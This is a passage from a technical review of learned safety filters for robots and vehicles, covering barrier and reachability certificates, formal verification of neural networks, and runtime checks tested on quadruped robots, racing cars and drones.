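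In tests, the learned safe set matched the exact one for a system with the same equations as the braking car. Kim and Kim then used the filter while a task policy learned to control a double pendulum on a cart and a one-legged hopping robot. They plot failures during training but don't state totals. The curves show substantially fewer failures than for three baselines: an unfiltered learner, one with an adaptive penalty for failure, and one with another learned filter. A version of their filter that switched abruptly to the safest action also did worse.

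After training, the program had a solution in all one million calls on three of the systems. On the hopping robot, it had no solution in 0.23% of calls. The hopper's velocity changes abruptly when its foot strikes the ground, which violates the smoothness assumptions.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines a quadratic program with model-free learning. It builds the steps of a quadratic program solver into a network and learns their parameters by reinforcement learning, which preserves a structure suited to formal verification.

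### Barriers compared with reachability values

The exact safety value has the largest safe set of any barrier. At 20 m/s it lets the car come within 25 m of the wall, whereas the high-order barrier and the one built from a gentle braking policy both required 50 m. The labels or the starting policy determine how much of the true safe set a learned barrier covers. The losses alone don't show which safe states are missing, because a valid barrier with a small safe set can satisfy the barrier conditions as well as one with a large set.

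Barriers are usually easier to train because fitting labels is ordinary supervised learning, and predicting the outcome of a fixed policy doesn't require searching for the best action. Full reinforcement learning is less stable and takes more computation, according to So and colleagues. But good labels require a simulator and a competent policy, so some of the difficulty moves to an earlier stage.

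The smoothness comes from the program, not from how h was trained, and a reachability value can serve as h. Suppose the car approaches the wall at 20 m/s with a task policy that always coasts. The override rule applies no braking until the car is about 25 m from the wall, then brakes at the full 8 m/s². If the same safety value is used as the barrier function h, with α = 1, braking starts at 45 m, rises gradually to about 6.5 m/s², and eases off as the car creeps towards the wall.

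The quadratic program uses the slopes of h at every step, so they matter more than under the override rule, which uses only the sign of V until it intervenes. The slopes can also change abruptly. If a car could pass an obstacle equally well on either side, the safety value has a kink along the centre line, and a small change in position can switch the correction from left to right.

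## Proving a learned certificate over a whole region of states

Training evaluates its losses at sampled states, but the safety arguments are valid only if their conditions hold at every state. ConDR's threshold shift, for example, depends on the largest violation at any state, which random samples can't establish. Formal verification treats the trained network as a fixed formula and proves a statement about it for every state in a region. Such proofs are practical only for small networks and systems with few state variables.

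### The two conditions

Let f_π(x) be the state that follows x when the fallback policy π acts for one control step. A certificate V is valid if two conditions hold at every state the machine can occupy:

- **Constraint satisfaction:** if V(x) ≥ 0, then g(x) ≥ 0.
- **Forward invariance:** if V(x) ≥ 0, then V(f_π(x)) ≥ 0.

Together, the two conditions imply that a machine that starts with V ≥ 0 and follows the fallback never enters the failure set. Neither condition involves the true safety value, so V need not approximate it accurately and can come from any training method, including one biased by discounting.

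A verifier proves the conditions by searching exhaustively for a counterexample, which is a state with V(x) ≥ 0 where g(x) or V(f_π(x)) is negative. If it finds none, the certificate is valid.

Forward invariance is usually the harder condition, and a certificate can violate it even when every state it certifies is recoverable. For the braking car with a top speed of 20 m/s, a network with a single ReLU unit can approximate the stopping distance by two straight pieces:

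W = d − 0.625v − 1.25 max(0, v − 10)

W equals the true safety value at 0, 10 and 20 m/s and lies below it in between, so it never certifies an unsafe state. When the car has 25 m left to stop and is moving at 20 m/s, W is zero. After 0.1 s of full braking, it has 23.04 m left and is moving at 19.2 m/s, where W = −0.46 m. The car will still stop in time, but it has left the certified set, so the certificate is invalid.

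For W never to fall under full braking, each piece must be at least as steep as the true stopping distance is at the top of that piece's speed range. This gives

W = d − 1.25v − 1.25 max(0, v − 10)

This certificate is valid, but at 20 m/s it requires a distance of 37.5 m instead of 25 m. The distance falls to 30 m with five pieces and to 27.5 m with ten. A larger network can therefore certify more of the safe set, but it is harder to verify.

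### How solvers cover every state

A ReLU unit outputs z = max(0, y), where y is its weighted input. Suppose y can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, describe the unit by four linear inequalities and a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ y, z ≥ 0, z ≤ y − l(1 − δ), z ≤ uδ

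The inequalities force z = y when δ = 1 and z = 0 when δ = 0. If the margin and the equations of motion are also piecewise linear, the search for a counterexample becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of units. Forward invariance involves the network's output at both the current and the next state, so each unit needs two δ variables. The one-unit car certificate has four cases, each a linear program. A network with two layers of 32 units has up to 2^128 cases, or about 10^38, before counting any network that models the machine's motion. Solvers skip most of them by first letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. If this looser problem has no solution, they can discard every case it contains.

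In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. They also introduced a solver, Reluplex, and tested it on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU units. One property they verified was that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. This property covers only a single piece of advice, whereas forward invariance would show that following the advice step after step avoids a collision.

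Reluplex is a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. Another solver, dReal, also handles sines and exponentials, so it works with smooth networks and nonlinear equations of motion. If dReal finds no counterexample, the certificate is proved, but a counterexample it reports may be spurious because it allows a small numerical tolerance.

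Bound propagation takes a box of states and passes upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer. This gives a range guaranteed to contain the output for every state in the box. If the condition holds at the worst end of the range, it holds throughout the box. Otherwise the program splits the box and checks each part, a procedure called branch and bound.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) analyses how the number of boxes grows. Its simplest bound uses only a limit on slope. If a condition holds with a margin of 0.5 at the centre of a box, and its slope is at most 2, it holds everywhere within 0.25 of the centre. Covering a region 5 units wide in each dimension with boxes that fit within that radius takes 225 boxes in two dimensions, about 244 million in six and 500 billion in eight. Adaptive splitting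 helps because it uses small boxes only where the margin is small, but the worst case is still exponential in the dimension. A bound that also uses the slope at the centre and a limit on curvature slows the growth. With this bound, halving the margin in six dimensions multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by 8 instead of 64.

### Training, searching and retraining

A newly trained network usually has many counterexamples, and a solver returns only one per call. Cersyve, the method of Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, therefore removes most of them with a cheaper search first:

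1. Train V on sampled states in the usual way.
2. Search for counterexamples in batches, following the slopes of the networks towards states that violate a condition. Retrain on what the search finds, and repeat until it finds almost nothing.
3. Run the mixed-integer solver. If it returns a counterexample, retrain on that state and try again. If it proves that none exists, stop.

Retraining tends to shrink the certified set, because lowering V is the easiest way to remove a counterexample. In some of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the set became empty. An empty set satisfies both conditions but is useless. To counteract this, Cersyve raises V during training at states outside the failure set that the fallback moves into the certified set in one step, because those states are also safe.

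Two further changes save computation. Counterexamples often lie near the boundary of the certified set, where an ordinary search repeatedly leaves the set, so Cersyve redirects the search along the boundary. It also encourages neighbouring states to activate the same ReLU units, which leaves the solver fewer linear pieces to examine. Yang and colleagues obtained verified certificates on all nine of their benchmark tasks, but report that verifying a fairly small network for a four-variable system can take more than two hours.

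*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search in the second stage. A gradient-based search explores only near its starting points, so it can miss violations elsewhere and cause the slow mixed-integer solver to run too early. The method instead samples states across the whole region, labels each by whether it violates a condition, and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the labels. The trees divide the region into boxes, and the method keeps those that should together cover a chosen share of the violations, such as 95%. It then draws new states from these boxes, checks each one exactly, and retrains the certificate on the confirmed counterexamples. The coverage is only probabilistic, but this doesn't weaken the final proof, which the mixed-integer solver still has to complete.

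The table compares the two searches, using value networks with two layers of 32 units. The certified share is the percentage of truly safe states that the certificate covers. Times are averages over three runs.

| System | State variables | Certified share, Cersyve (%) | Certified share, box search (%) | Total time, Cersyve (min) | Total time, box search (min) | Final proof, box search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
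| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 97 | 21 | 52 |
| Racing car | 4 | no proof | 61.6 | over 150 | 29 | 9 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9 | 45.0 | 139 | 33 | 5 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0 | 69.9 | 133 | 29 | 70 |

The box search was faster on every system, but it certified substantially more only on the robot arm and the racing car. Clement and colleagues explain that boxes fit the violating region poorly on the cart-pole because its boundary is curved. Searching and retraining took most of the time, rather than the final proof. On the robot arm, the box search needed about 2,100 iterations to produce a verified certificate, while retraining on counterexamples from plain random sampling produced none in 5,000.

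"Truly safe" here means the fallback avoids failure for 100 steps. States that only a better policy could save don't count, so the certificates may cover a smaller share of the full safe set than the table suggests. Clement and colleagues also doubled the layer width, but only for the pendulum, so the results provide little evidence about larger networks in higher dimensions.

### The racing car

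Clement and colleagues used one of these certificates as a filter for a one-tenth-scale racing car. The four state variables are the car's sideways offset and heading error relative to a planned path, and the free space to its left and right. The filter applies the basic override rule to the steering, and its fallback steers towards the middle of the free corridor.

In a physics simulator with five random obstacle layouts, disturbed measurements and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, the task controller alone collided in all five runs and the fallback alone in four. The car with the filter never collided, and the filter's intervention rate averaged 58%. Five successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, even if the layouts were independent samples from the conditions of use. The physical car, using the same certificate, also drove around six obstacles on a new track.

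The proof implies that the fallback alone keeps the car safe from any certified state, so at least one assumption must have failed in the runs where the four collisions under the fallback occurred. One candidate is the verified model's assumption that the free room on each side stays constant. When a new obstacle comes into view, the room on one side drops suddenly, which can put the car outside the certified set without any steering mistake.

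When the car is outside the certified set, the full system brakes, but the proof doesn't cover braking. The verified model describes the car's path by distance travelled and has no variable for speed, so it can't show whether the car will stop in time. Braking may come too late, as with the car 24 m from a wall at 20 m/s. The published results don't separate the effect of braking from that of the fallback's steering, so it's hard to tell how much of the success came from the certificate.

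### When the verified model is itself a network

The proof also depends on a second approximation. The mixed-integer solver needs piecewise-linear equations, so Clement and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, train a ReLU network to approximate the machine's motion under the fallback. The solver verifies forward invariance for this network. The safety theorem assumes that the network predicts the motion exactly at every certified state, which no trained network does.

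The error matters only when the fallback acts, because the filter checks the task controller's actions with the original equations. Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin to cover the error. If the model is wrong by at most e and the slope of V is at most L, the solver should require V at the predicted next state to be at least L × e rather than just zero.

The valid two-piece car certificate has a slope of 1 in distance and up to 2.5 in speed, so model errors of 0.05 m and 0.02 m/s per step could change W by 0.1 m. At 20 m/s, a braking step of a tenth of a second raises W by only 0.04 m. The proof would therefore fail once the margin for model error is included, although it would pass without it, and the engineer would have to train a more cautious certificate.

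The limit e must also hold at every certified state. Measuring the model's error only on test samples would leave other states unchecked, which is the problem verification was meant to solve. When the original equations are known, a solver can bound the difference between them and the network. Otherwise, the bound must come from another source. Wei and colleagues treat model error as a disturbance and note that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the bound on that error. Clement and colleagues' two conditions include no disturbance, so their proof doesn't cover a slippery patch of track even if the neural model is perfect.

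### From a bounded residual to inner and outer safe sets

A different proof shows how far a learned value can be from the true one. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, apply it to networks trained in the manner of DeepReach. Suppose the learned V differs from the margin by at most ε₁ at τ = 0, and its residual is at most ε₂ at every state and time. The learned value is then within

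ε = ε₁ + ε₂τ

of the true value. States with V ≥ ε form an inner set that contains only safe states. States with V ≥ −ε form an outer set that contains every safe state. For a horizon of 2.5 seconds, with ε₁ = 0.1 m and ε₂ = 0.4 m/s, a learned value of at least 1.1 m proves the car safe and one below −1.1 m proves it unsafe. Values in between leave the question open.

This resembles ConDR's shifted threshold, except that dReal proves the bound instead of estimating it from samples. dReal would have to rule out errors like the thin strip in the conveyor example before it could certify a small residual. When dReal finds a violation, CARe adds training points nearby and repeats the process. Training also penalises the largest error in each batch, because the worst residual anywhere determines ε for the whole region. The published case study has two state variables, position and velocity.

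*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a value trained by reinforcement learning. This value is a discounted sum that is zero if the system never enters a target set and negative if it does. If the discount rate is λ and the residual is at most ε, the value is wrong by at most ε/λ, provided the error at the start of the horizon is also at most ε/λ. With λ = 1, dReal proved a residual of at most 0.1 for a network with two layers of 40 units, trained on the same kind of two-variable system.

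The resulting sets are less informative than they appear. The true value is never above zero, so a learned value within 0.1 of it is never above 0.1. The outer set contains every state whose learned value is at most 0.1, so it covers the entire region. If the target is a failure set, the method can't prove any state safe. The inner set proves that the system can reach the target, but discounting limits its extent. In the test, the value can't fall below −0.5, and its magnitude shrinks by a factor of e for every second before arrival. With an accurate network, the inner set would therefore leave out states more than about 1.6 seconds from the target.

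A residual bound can also fail near the edge of the checked region. For example, if every trajectory leaves the region and enters a target just outside it, a value of zero throughout the region satisfies the equation exactly but is wrong. A residual bound therefore requires either a region that the system can't leave or correct values along the region's edge. Solanki and colleagues derive their error bound in two ways, only one of which explicitly assumes that the system stays inside the region. They use the other in their test, where the system can leave the region, so the certified error may not hold near the edge.

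### Certificates that score actions

Checking a proposed action with V requires predicting the next state. A certificate Q(x, u) scores the action directly, so the filter needs no equations of motion while the machine runs. Li and colleagues adapt the two conditions to Q. If Q(x, u) ≥ 0, then x must lie outside the failure set, and some action u′ must have a non-negative score at the next state.

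The condition is harder to verify because it requires only that "some action" be suitable, so a solver would have to search for the best u′ at every next state. Li and colleagues avoid this search by training a policy network to output u′. If the network's action has a non-negative score at every next state, a suitable action always exists. The proof can fail if the policy network is poor, but an invalid certificate still can't pass.

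Adding the action as an input also made it more likely that no certified set would remain after verification. This happened on all four benchmark tasks with an ordinary network of two 32-unit layers. Li and colleagues' design processes the state in one branch and the state with the action in another, then multiplies the two outputs. This structure reflects how a small change in the action affects the safety value in proportion to a factor that depends on the state. The multiplication makes the program quadratic, but their solver can still handle it.

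With this design, the verified sets had sizes between 0.47 and 0.69 on tasks with three to six inputs (states and actions combined). On the simplest task, verification reduced the set from 0.78 to 0.53. The filter runs without the equations of motion, but the proof requires them, so the guarantee still depends on the model.

### Larger networks and more dimensions

Bound propagation can handle larger networks than the methods above, and it isn't limited to ReLU units. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) apply it to barrier functions in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. The barrier condition involves the gradient of h, so they extend the method to bound a network's gradient as well as its output. They combine these bounds with bounds on the equations of motion, and split the region into smaller and smaller triangles, or their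 higher-dimensional equivalents, until they can determine whether the condition holds on each one.

A successful proof shows that at every certified state some action within the actuator limits satisfies the barrier condition. For a filter with a single barrier, the quadratic program therefore has a solution at these states. The proof assumes continuous control and no disturbance.

On two networks, each with two layers of 64 units, the method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took about 11 and 30 minutes. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. Vertovec and colleagues ran the method on an inexpensive graphics card with 6 GB of memory. But their systems had only two to four state variables, and the slowest proof took 36 minutes and required checking three million pieces.

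Wei and colleagues verify Lyapunov functions for systems with up to eight variables. A Lyapunov function proves that a controller brings a system close to a resting point and keeps it there. Part of the proof, that the function keeps decreasing, resembles forward invariance. They verify this part for every disturbance within a given bound, and the table shows how long that took on one GPU for two-layer networks.

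| System | State variables | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 13 s |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h |

Deeper networks also took longer. On the cart-pole, going from two layers to four raised the time from 13 to 78 seconds. Halving the limit on the network's slope cut the robot arm's time to 5.1 hours, but a flatter network is harder to train. Between six and eight variables, the time grew about eightfold per added variable. At that rate, a proof for the 13-variable quadrotor used to test ConDR and MADR would take about 40 years, though this is only a rough estimate because the systems differ in more than dimension.

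## Deciding at each step whether to override: value checks and simulated fallbacks

While the machine runs, a filter can check whether it could still recover after the next action. This check doesn't have to cover states the machine will never visit, as a proof over a whole region does. Looking up the learned safety value of the next state takes the least computation. Simulating the fallback against a learned adversary takes more. A simulation that covers every disturbance within the bound takes the most, but it is the only one of the three that gives a guarantee.

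### Checking the learned value against a threshold

A value check allows the task action if the learned V at the next state is at least some threshold ε. It takes one pass through a small network.

With this check, the coasting car at 20 m/s starts braking at 26 m, because another coasting step would give V = −1 m. Hsu and colleagues instead compare V at the current state with ε. With ε = 0, their rule lets the car coast at 26 m, where V is still positive, so the car starts braking at 24 m and hits the wall at 4 m/s. To prevent this, ε must be at least the most that V can fall in one step, which is 2 m at this speed.

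A threshold also protects against errors in the learned value if they are smaller than ε. Suppose the network may overstate V by up to 1.5 m. At 26 m, it could score the next state at +0.5 m, and a filter with ε = 0 would let the car coast into a collision. With ε = 1.5 m, the filter brakes at 26 m at the latest. If the network is exact, the filter brakes at 28 m, one step earlier than necessary.

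Nobody knows the largest error, so engineers tune the threshold ε by testing. Hsu and colleagues could do this on their five-variable robot car because the exact solution gave them a worst-case disturbance to test against. Systems with more variables have no exact solution to provide one. Tuning the threshold also doesn't improve a weak fallback.

### Simulating the fallback against a learned adversary

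Simulation tests the fallback itself. The filter copies the current state into a simulator, applies the task action for one step, and then switches to the fallback. Throughout the simulation, the disturbance policy from training acts against the machine. The filter passes the action if the simulated machine stays out of the failure set and, under a reach-avoid objective, also reaches the target set.

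Nguyen and colleagues found simulating the fallback more reliable than relying on their critic. The simulator computes the motion using the same fallback that will run on the machine, so the learned disturbance is the main source of uncertainty. Each override also leaves a record of the simulated failure that prompted it, which an engineer can replay.

A simulated failure is much stronger evidence than a simulated success. The fallback is safe from a state only if it survives every allowed sequence of disturbances, so a single sequence that defeats it proves that it isn't safe, even if a poor adversary chose that sequence. Surviving one sequence leaves infinitely many others untested. Surviving the worst possible adversary would prove the fallback safe from that state, but the learned adversary is only the worst one that training found.

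Suppose the car may lose up to 2 m/s² of braking, but the adversary has learned to take away only 1 m/s². The car is 34 m from the wall at 20 m/s and could stop in 33.3 m at worst. The task policy proposes to coast for a step, which would bring the car to 32 m from the wall. In the simulation with the learned adversary, the car then stops in 28.6 m, so the filter passes the action. If the brakes lose the full 2 m/s², the car hits the wall at 4 m/s.

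A simulated failure shows only that the fallback being tested can fail. A better one might have recovered, so a weak fallback still causes needless overrides.

### Checking every allowed disturbance

To obtain a guarantee, Hsu and colleagues keep the learned fallback but drop the learned adversary. Their ISAACS runtime certificate computes a tube of states that contains every run the disturbances could produce:

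1. Simulate the machine without disturbances, using the task action for one step and the learned fallback for the next H steps. This gives a reference trajectory.
2. Linearise the equations of motion around the reference and compute a tracking controller, which steers the machine back towards the reference whenever it deviates.
3. Compute an error set R_τ for each step τ, containing every deviation from the reference that is possible by then.
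4. Check that the reference plus its error set stays clear of the failure set at every step, and that the tracking controller's corrections stay within the actuator limits.
5. If everything passes, apply the task action and store the reference with its tracking controller. If not, follow the plan stored at the last successful check.

The error sets grow from step to step according to

R_{τ+1} = A_τ R_τ ⊕ B_τ D ⊕ E_τ

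The matrix A_τ describes how one tracking step changes an existing deviation. The set B_τ D contains the new deviations that disturbances within the bound D can add, and E_τ bounds the linearisation error. The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other.

The tracking controller keeps the tube narrow. In the tests, disturbances could push the robot car sideways at up to 0.1 m/s, or 1 cm per step. Without correction, this alone could move the car 50 cm in 50 steps. A car in the middle of the road had 50 cm free on either side, so the tube would have filled the road. If steering removes a fifth of the sideways error at each step, the error from this push never exceeds 5 cm, because at 5 cm each step removes as much as the disturbance can add.

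The theorem states that if the check passes, the machine stays out of the failure set for at least H + 1 steps under any disturbances in D. After the task action, the deviation lies in R_1. If it lies in R_τ at one step, the tracking controller brings it into R_{τ+1} at the next, because that set contains every possible result. When the check passes, no state in the tube is a failure.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the learned fallback is, because the fallback only supplies a reference trajectory. If that trajectory runs into an obstacle, it fails the check and the machine continues with its previous plan. But if the fallback is very poor, the first check might never pass, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

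The theorem needs valid bounds on both the real disturbance and the linearisation error. In their experiment, Hsu and colleagues enlarged the disturbance bound by 5% instead of computing a bound on the linearisation error. For the sideways push, this allows an extra half millimetre per step. At 2 m/s and a heading 30° off the road's direction, the linearisation error reaches that size when the heading deviates from the reference by about 6°. The tracking controller may well have kept deviations smaller, but the 5% allowance is an estimate, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the filter in the test.

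The guarantee also lasts for only a finite time. If no new check passes before the stored plan runs out, the filter falls back on the raw learned policy. For the guarantee to hold indefinitely, the whole tube must also enter a controlled-invariant target set within the horizon.

### What the guarantee cost on the robot car

The table compares the rules on the 395 selected starting states, with the exact solution's disturbance attacking the car.

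| Runtime rule | Work at each step | Safe runs (%) | What a successful check proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value, ε = 0 | one network evaluation | 94 | nothing |
| Learned value, ε = 0.05 | one network evaluation | 100 | nothing |
| Simulation against the learned adversary | one simulated run | 99 | the fallback survives this adversary |
| Error sets over 50 steps | one simulated run and its error sets | 100 | no failure for 51 steps |

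Hsu and colleagues write in their summary that the filters without a guarantee "can fail, but rarely do". The simulation against the learned adversary intervened only slightly more often than the exact solution. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the filter with error sets overrode the task policy about five times as often as the exact one. The threshold of 0.05 led to a similar number of overrides, so on this car the guarantee required no more overrides than a well-tuned threshold.

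The filter with error sets reached 100% only with a long horizon, because at short horizons it has the same weakness as any avoid-only check.

### The gameplay filter on four-legged robots

Nguyen and colleagues wanted a filter for walking robots with 36 state variables and thought error sets were too conservative. Their gameplay filter simulates a single match between the learned fallback and the learned adversary.

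Half of the 36 variables describe the position and orientation of the torso and the angles of the 12 joints, and the other half describe how fast these change. The robot's actions are changes in the joint angles. The adversary chooses a force within the 50 N bound and the point on the torso where the force is applied. Each match lasts up to three seconds. The robot wins if it reaches its low stance without falling, with all four feet down and almost no movement. A simple position controller then holds the stance. The simulator is a standard physics engine with the manufacturer's model of the robot. The filter uses no cameras.

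In the main test, a Spirit S40 robot walked to a goal with a hand-written gait as its task policy, while a person tugged on a rope tied to its torso. In a second test, which was outside the specification, it crossed a small area with a 15° slope and two foam mounds, 5 and 15 cm high.

| Controller | Tug runs without a fall | Tugs withstood | Tugs up to about 55 N withstood | Terrain runs without a fall | Time to cross the terrain (s) |
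|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 33 of 35 | 10 of 10 | 41 |
| Value check | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 10 | 34 |
| Gait alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 16 |

In each of the gameplay filter's three failed runs, the pull peaked at 52.7 N or more, slightly above the bound. With the value check, the robot fell in a run where the pull never exceeded 40 N. But Nguyen and colleagues warn against fine comparisons, because nobody can repeat exactly the same tugs by hand. If the two filters were equally good, a gap as large as 7 to 4 in favour of the gameplay filter would arise by chance about 18% of the time, and one as large as in the terrain result less than 2% of the time.

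The gameplay filter controlled the robot 17% of the time in successful tug runs, compared with 10% for the value check. Nguyen and colleagues consider this interference proportionate. With tugging, the robot reached the goal in about 26 seconds under either filter. On the rough terrain, however, it took two and a half times as long as in the successful runs with the gait alone.

The tug test was repeated on a second robot, the Unitree Go2, with identical training settings. The gameplay filter kept the robot upright in 8 of 10 runs, including all five in which the pull stayed within 50 N. It withstood one pull of 215 N, and both failures involved pulls of more than 100 N. The hand-written gait alone fell in all ten runs, but the filter made it about as robust as the manufacturer's own walking controller, which stayed upright in 7 of 10.

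Separate pulling tests on the S40 compared fallbacks. The policy trained against an adversary withstood 100 to 150 N, depending on the direction, while one trained with random disturbances withstood only 43 to 72 N. The stance controller, which just holds a pose, did better than either, with 140 to 174 N. This helps explain why the reach-avoid objective worked when the avoid-only policy flipped the robot over. A reach-avoid policy has to finish in a pose that is easy to hold, whereas the avoid-only objective doesn't limit how violently the policy reacts.

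### A new adversary against the same filter

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the filter against an adversary it hadn't trained with. For each controller in the table, they trained a new adversary in simulation to defeat it, then ran 1,000 games for every pairing. The figures are percentages of games without a fall.

| Controller | Against its own new adversary | Against the most damaging of the four | Against random forces |
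|---|---|---|---|
| Gait alone | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Learned fallback alone | 37 | 17 | 88 |
| Gait with value check | 44 | 10 | 86 |
| Gait with gameplay filter | 3 | 3 | 84 |

The gameplay filter had no failures at any horizon in an earlier simulated test, but it failed in 97% of games here. This is probably because it lets the fragile gait continue whenever the original adversary can't exploit it, which leaves it vulnerable to a different adversary. The adversary trained against the gameplay filter was also the most damaging to the other two learned controllers, so the high failure rate partly reflects a stronger opponent. Some starting states may have been impossible to recover from, since even random forces caused a fall in about one game in seven.

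Tests with random forces would have shown almost none of this, because all three learned controllers look equally good in them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method shouldn't be "placed in sole charge of a truly safety-critical system".

### Allowing for computing delay

The robot keeps moving while the gameplay filter computes its three-second simulation, so the filter decides in blocks of ten steps. While the robot carries out one block, the computer simulates the next, and the result determines whether the task policy or the fallback runs during the next block. The simulation ran on one core of a laptop processor, which the robot called over a wireless link about 3.5 times a second. The link accounted for about 70% of the delay.

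A filter that takes longer to decide brakes earlier. Suppose the car's filter decides every 0.3 s, during which the car covers 6 m at 20 m/s. At the start of each 0.3 s block, the action for the next 6 m is already fixed, and the filter must decide about the 6 m after that. It can allow coasting only if the car is at least 37 m from the wall, so that 25 m remain for braking after those 12 m. Just below 37 m, it orders braking for the next block, which begins almost 31 m from the wall. Braking therefore starts between 25 and 31 m from the wall, instead of between 25 and 27 m with an instant decision every 0.1 s. This is safe as long as the filter correctly predicts the state at the start of the next block, so the simulation has to include disturbances during the delay.

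*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by filtering footsteps instead of joint movements. Its walking policy takes target positions for the feet and runs 50 times a second. The filter runs three times a second on one GPU and simulates the planned footsteps about five steps ahead. If it predicts a collision, it tries 512 alternative sequences in each of three rounds and combines the results, giving more weight to those that do better on safety and the task. The robot keeps its balance during the search because the walking policy runs without waiting for the filter's result.

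This also avoids the abrupt switch to a fallback that ignores the task, which Shirwatkar and colleagues criticise in earlier filters. In simulated clutter, the robot touched obstacles less often than with a barrier or reachability filter, both of which modelled it as a simple wheeled vehicle, but contact still occurred in about 30 time steps per episode. The search penalises collisions heavily but does not rule them out, assumes known obstacle positions and includes no adversary, so it offers no guarantee.

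### Keeping the last safe plan in reserve

Model predictive control has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which can be too slow for a small onboard computer. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, train a network to output the whole sequence at once, and add an online check:

1. Simulate the network's plan from the current state.
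2. Accept it if it respects every constraint, ends in a target set and costs no more than the plan in reserve. Otherwise use the plan in reserve.
3. Carry out the first action of the chosen plan.
4. Keep the rest of that plan, add one action from a controller known to hold the machine in the target set, and store the result as the new reserve.

Suppose a car is 28 m from a wall and moving at 20 m/s, and its reserve plan is to brake fully until it stops, then keep the brakes on. The network outputs a plan to coast for four steps before braking. In the simulation, the car starts braking 20 m from the wall, 5 m less than it needs to stop, so the real car follows the reserve plan immediately and stops 3 m from the wall.

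Hose and colleagues prove that the machine then stays within its constraints for all time and converges to its goal, however well or badly the network imitates the optimiser. The machine needs a safe plan at the start, which is easy to construct if it begins at rest. The target set removes the finite limit in the ISAACS theorem. But the proof assumes that the machine moves exactly as the model predicts, so it doesn't cover disturbances such as a wet road, on which the reserve plan from the example would take the car into the wall.

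They tested the method in simulation on a ten-variable quadcopter flying near a wall and on a two-variable chemical reactor.

| System | Safe runs, network alone (%) | Safe runs, with check (%) | Steps using the reserve plan (%) | Time per step, with check (ms) | Time per step, full optimisation (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 99.9 | 100 | 48.8 | 0.08 | 430 |
| Quadcopter | 84.8 | 100 | 8.2 | 0.21 | 1,592 |

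In one run without the check, the network's plans were safe for the first 0.6 seconds, but the quadcopter hit the wall 0.3 seconds later. The reactor used the reserve plan often, but the check nearly always rejected the network's plan because of its cost, not because it was unsafe.

Much of the computation moves offline. For the quadcopter, solving 9.6 million planning problems to create the training data took about 4,100 processor-core hours, and training the network took another 37 hours. The network still produced an acceptable plan from only 72% of random test states. To raise that share, Hose and colleagues trained the network on plans that keep some distance from the constraints, so that small imitation errors don't violate them.

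### Certifying the states around the current one

All these checks start from a single estimated state, which may be slightly wrong. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* instead certifies a ball of states around the estimate. It simulates the learned policy without disturbances, records the actions, and asks how far any run with the same actions could stray from this reference. If the ball has radius ρ and the disturbance has size at most δ, the distance after t steps is at most

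Δ_t = L^t ρ + (1 + L + … + L^(t−1)) L_d δ

Here L is the largest factor by which one step can magnify a difference between two states, and L_d is the corresponding factor for disturbances. The filter then multiplies Δ_t by the margin's steepest slope and subtracts the result from each margin along the reference. If the target margin is still positive at some step, and the safety margin is still positive up to that step, every state in the ball can reach the target without failing.

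The bound is quick to compute but loosens rapidly as the horizon grows. For the braking car with steps of 0.1 s, L is about 1.05. Without disturbances, the formula gives a ball of initial radius 0.1 a radius of 0.35 after 25 steps, while the true radius is 0.29. After 100 steps, the formula gives about 15 and the true radius is about 1. The ISAACS certificate can keep its sets smaller because its tracking controller corrects deviations, whereas here the actions are fixed in advance.

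A second method uses linear upper and lower bounds on the equations of motion to enclose the possible states. It then finds the smallest value of each margin within that enclosure by solving second-order cone programs, optimisation problems that standard software handles efficiently. This takes longer but can give tighter results. Both methods ran ten checks a second on a drone race with 12 state variables and a highway overtaking task with ten. They looked only 15 and 30 steps ahead.

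In the drone race, the learned policy had to overtake another drone and fly through a gate without knowing the other drone's exact acceleration. It succeeded in 89% of simulated runs from random starts that the learned value function classified as safe, and in 100% of runs from starts certified with cone programs. On the highway, the success rates were 99.2% and 100%. The simulated disturbances were random, so these runs were only a weak test of the certificate.

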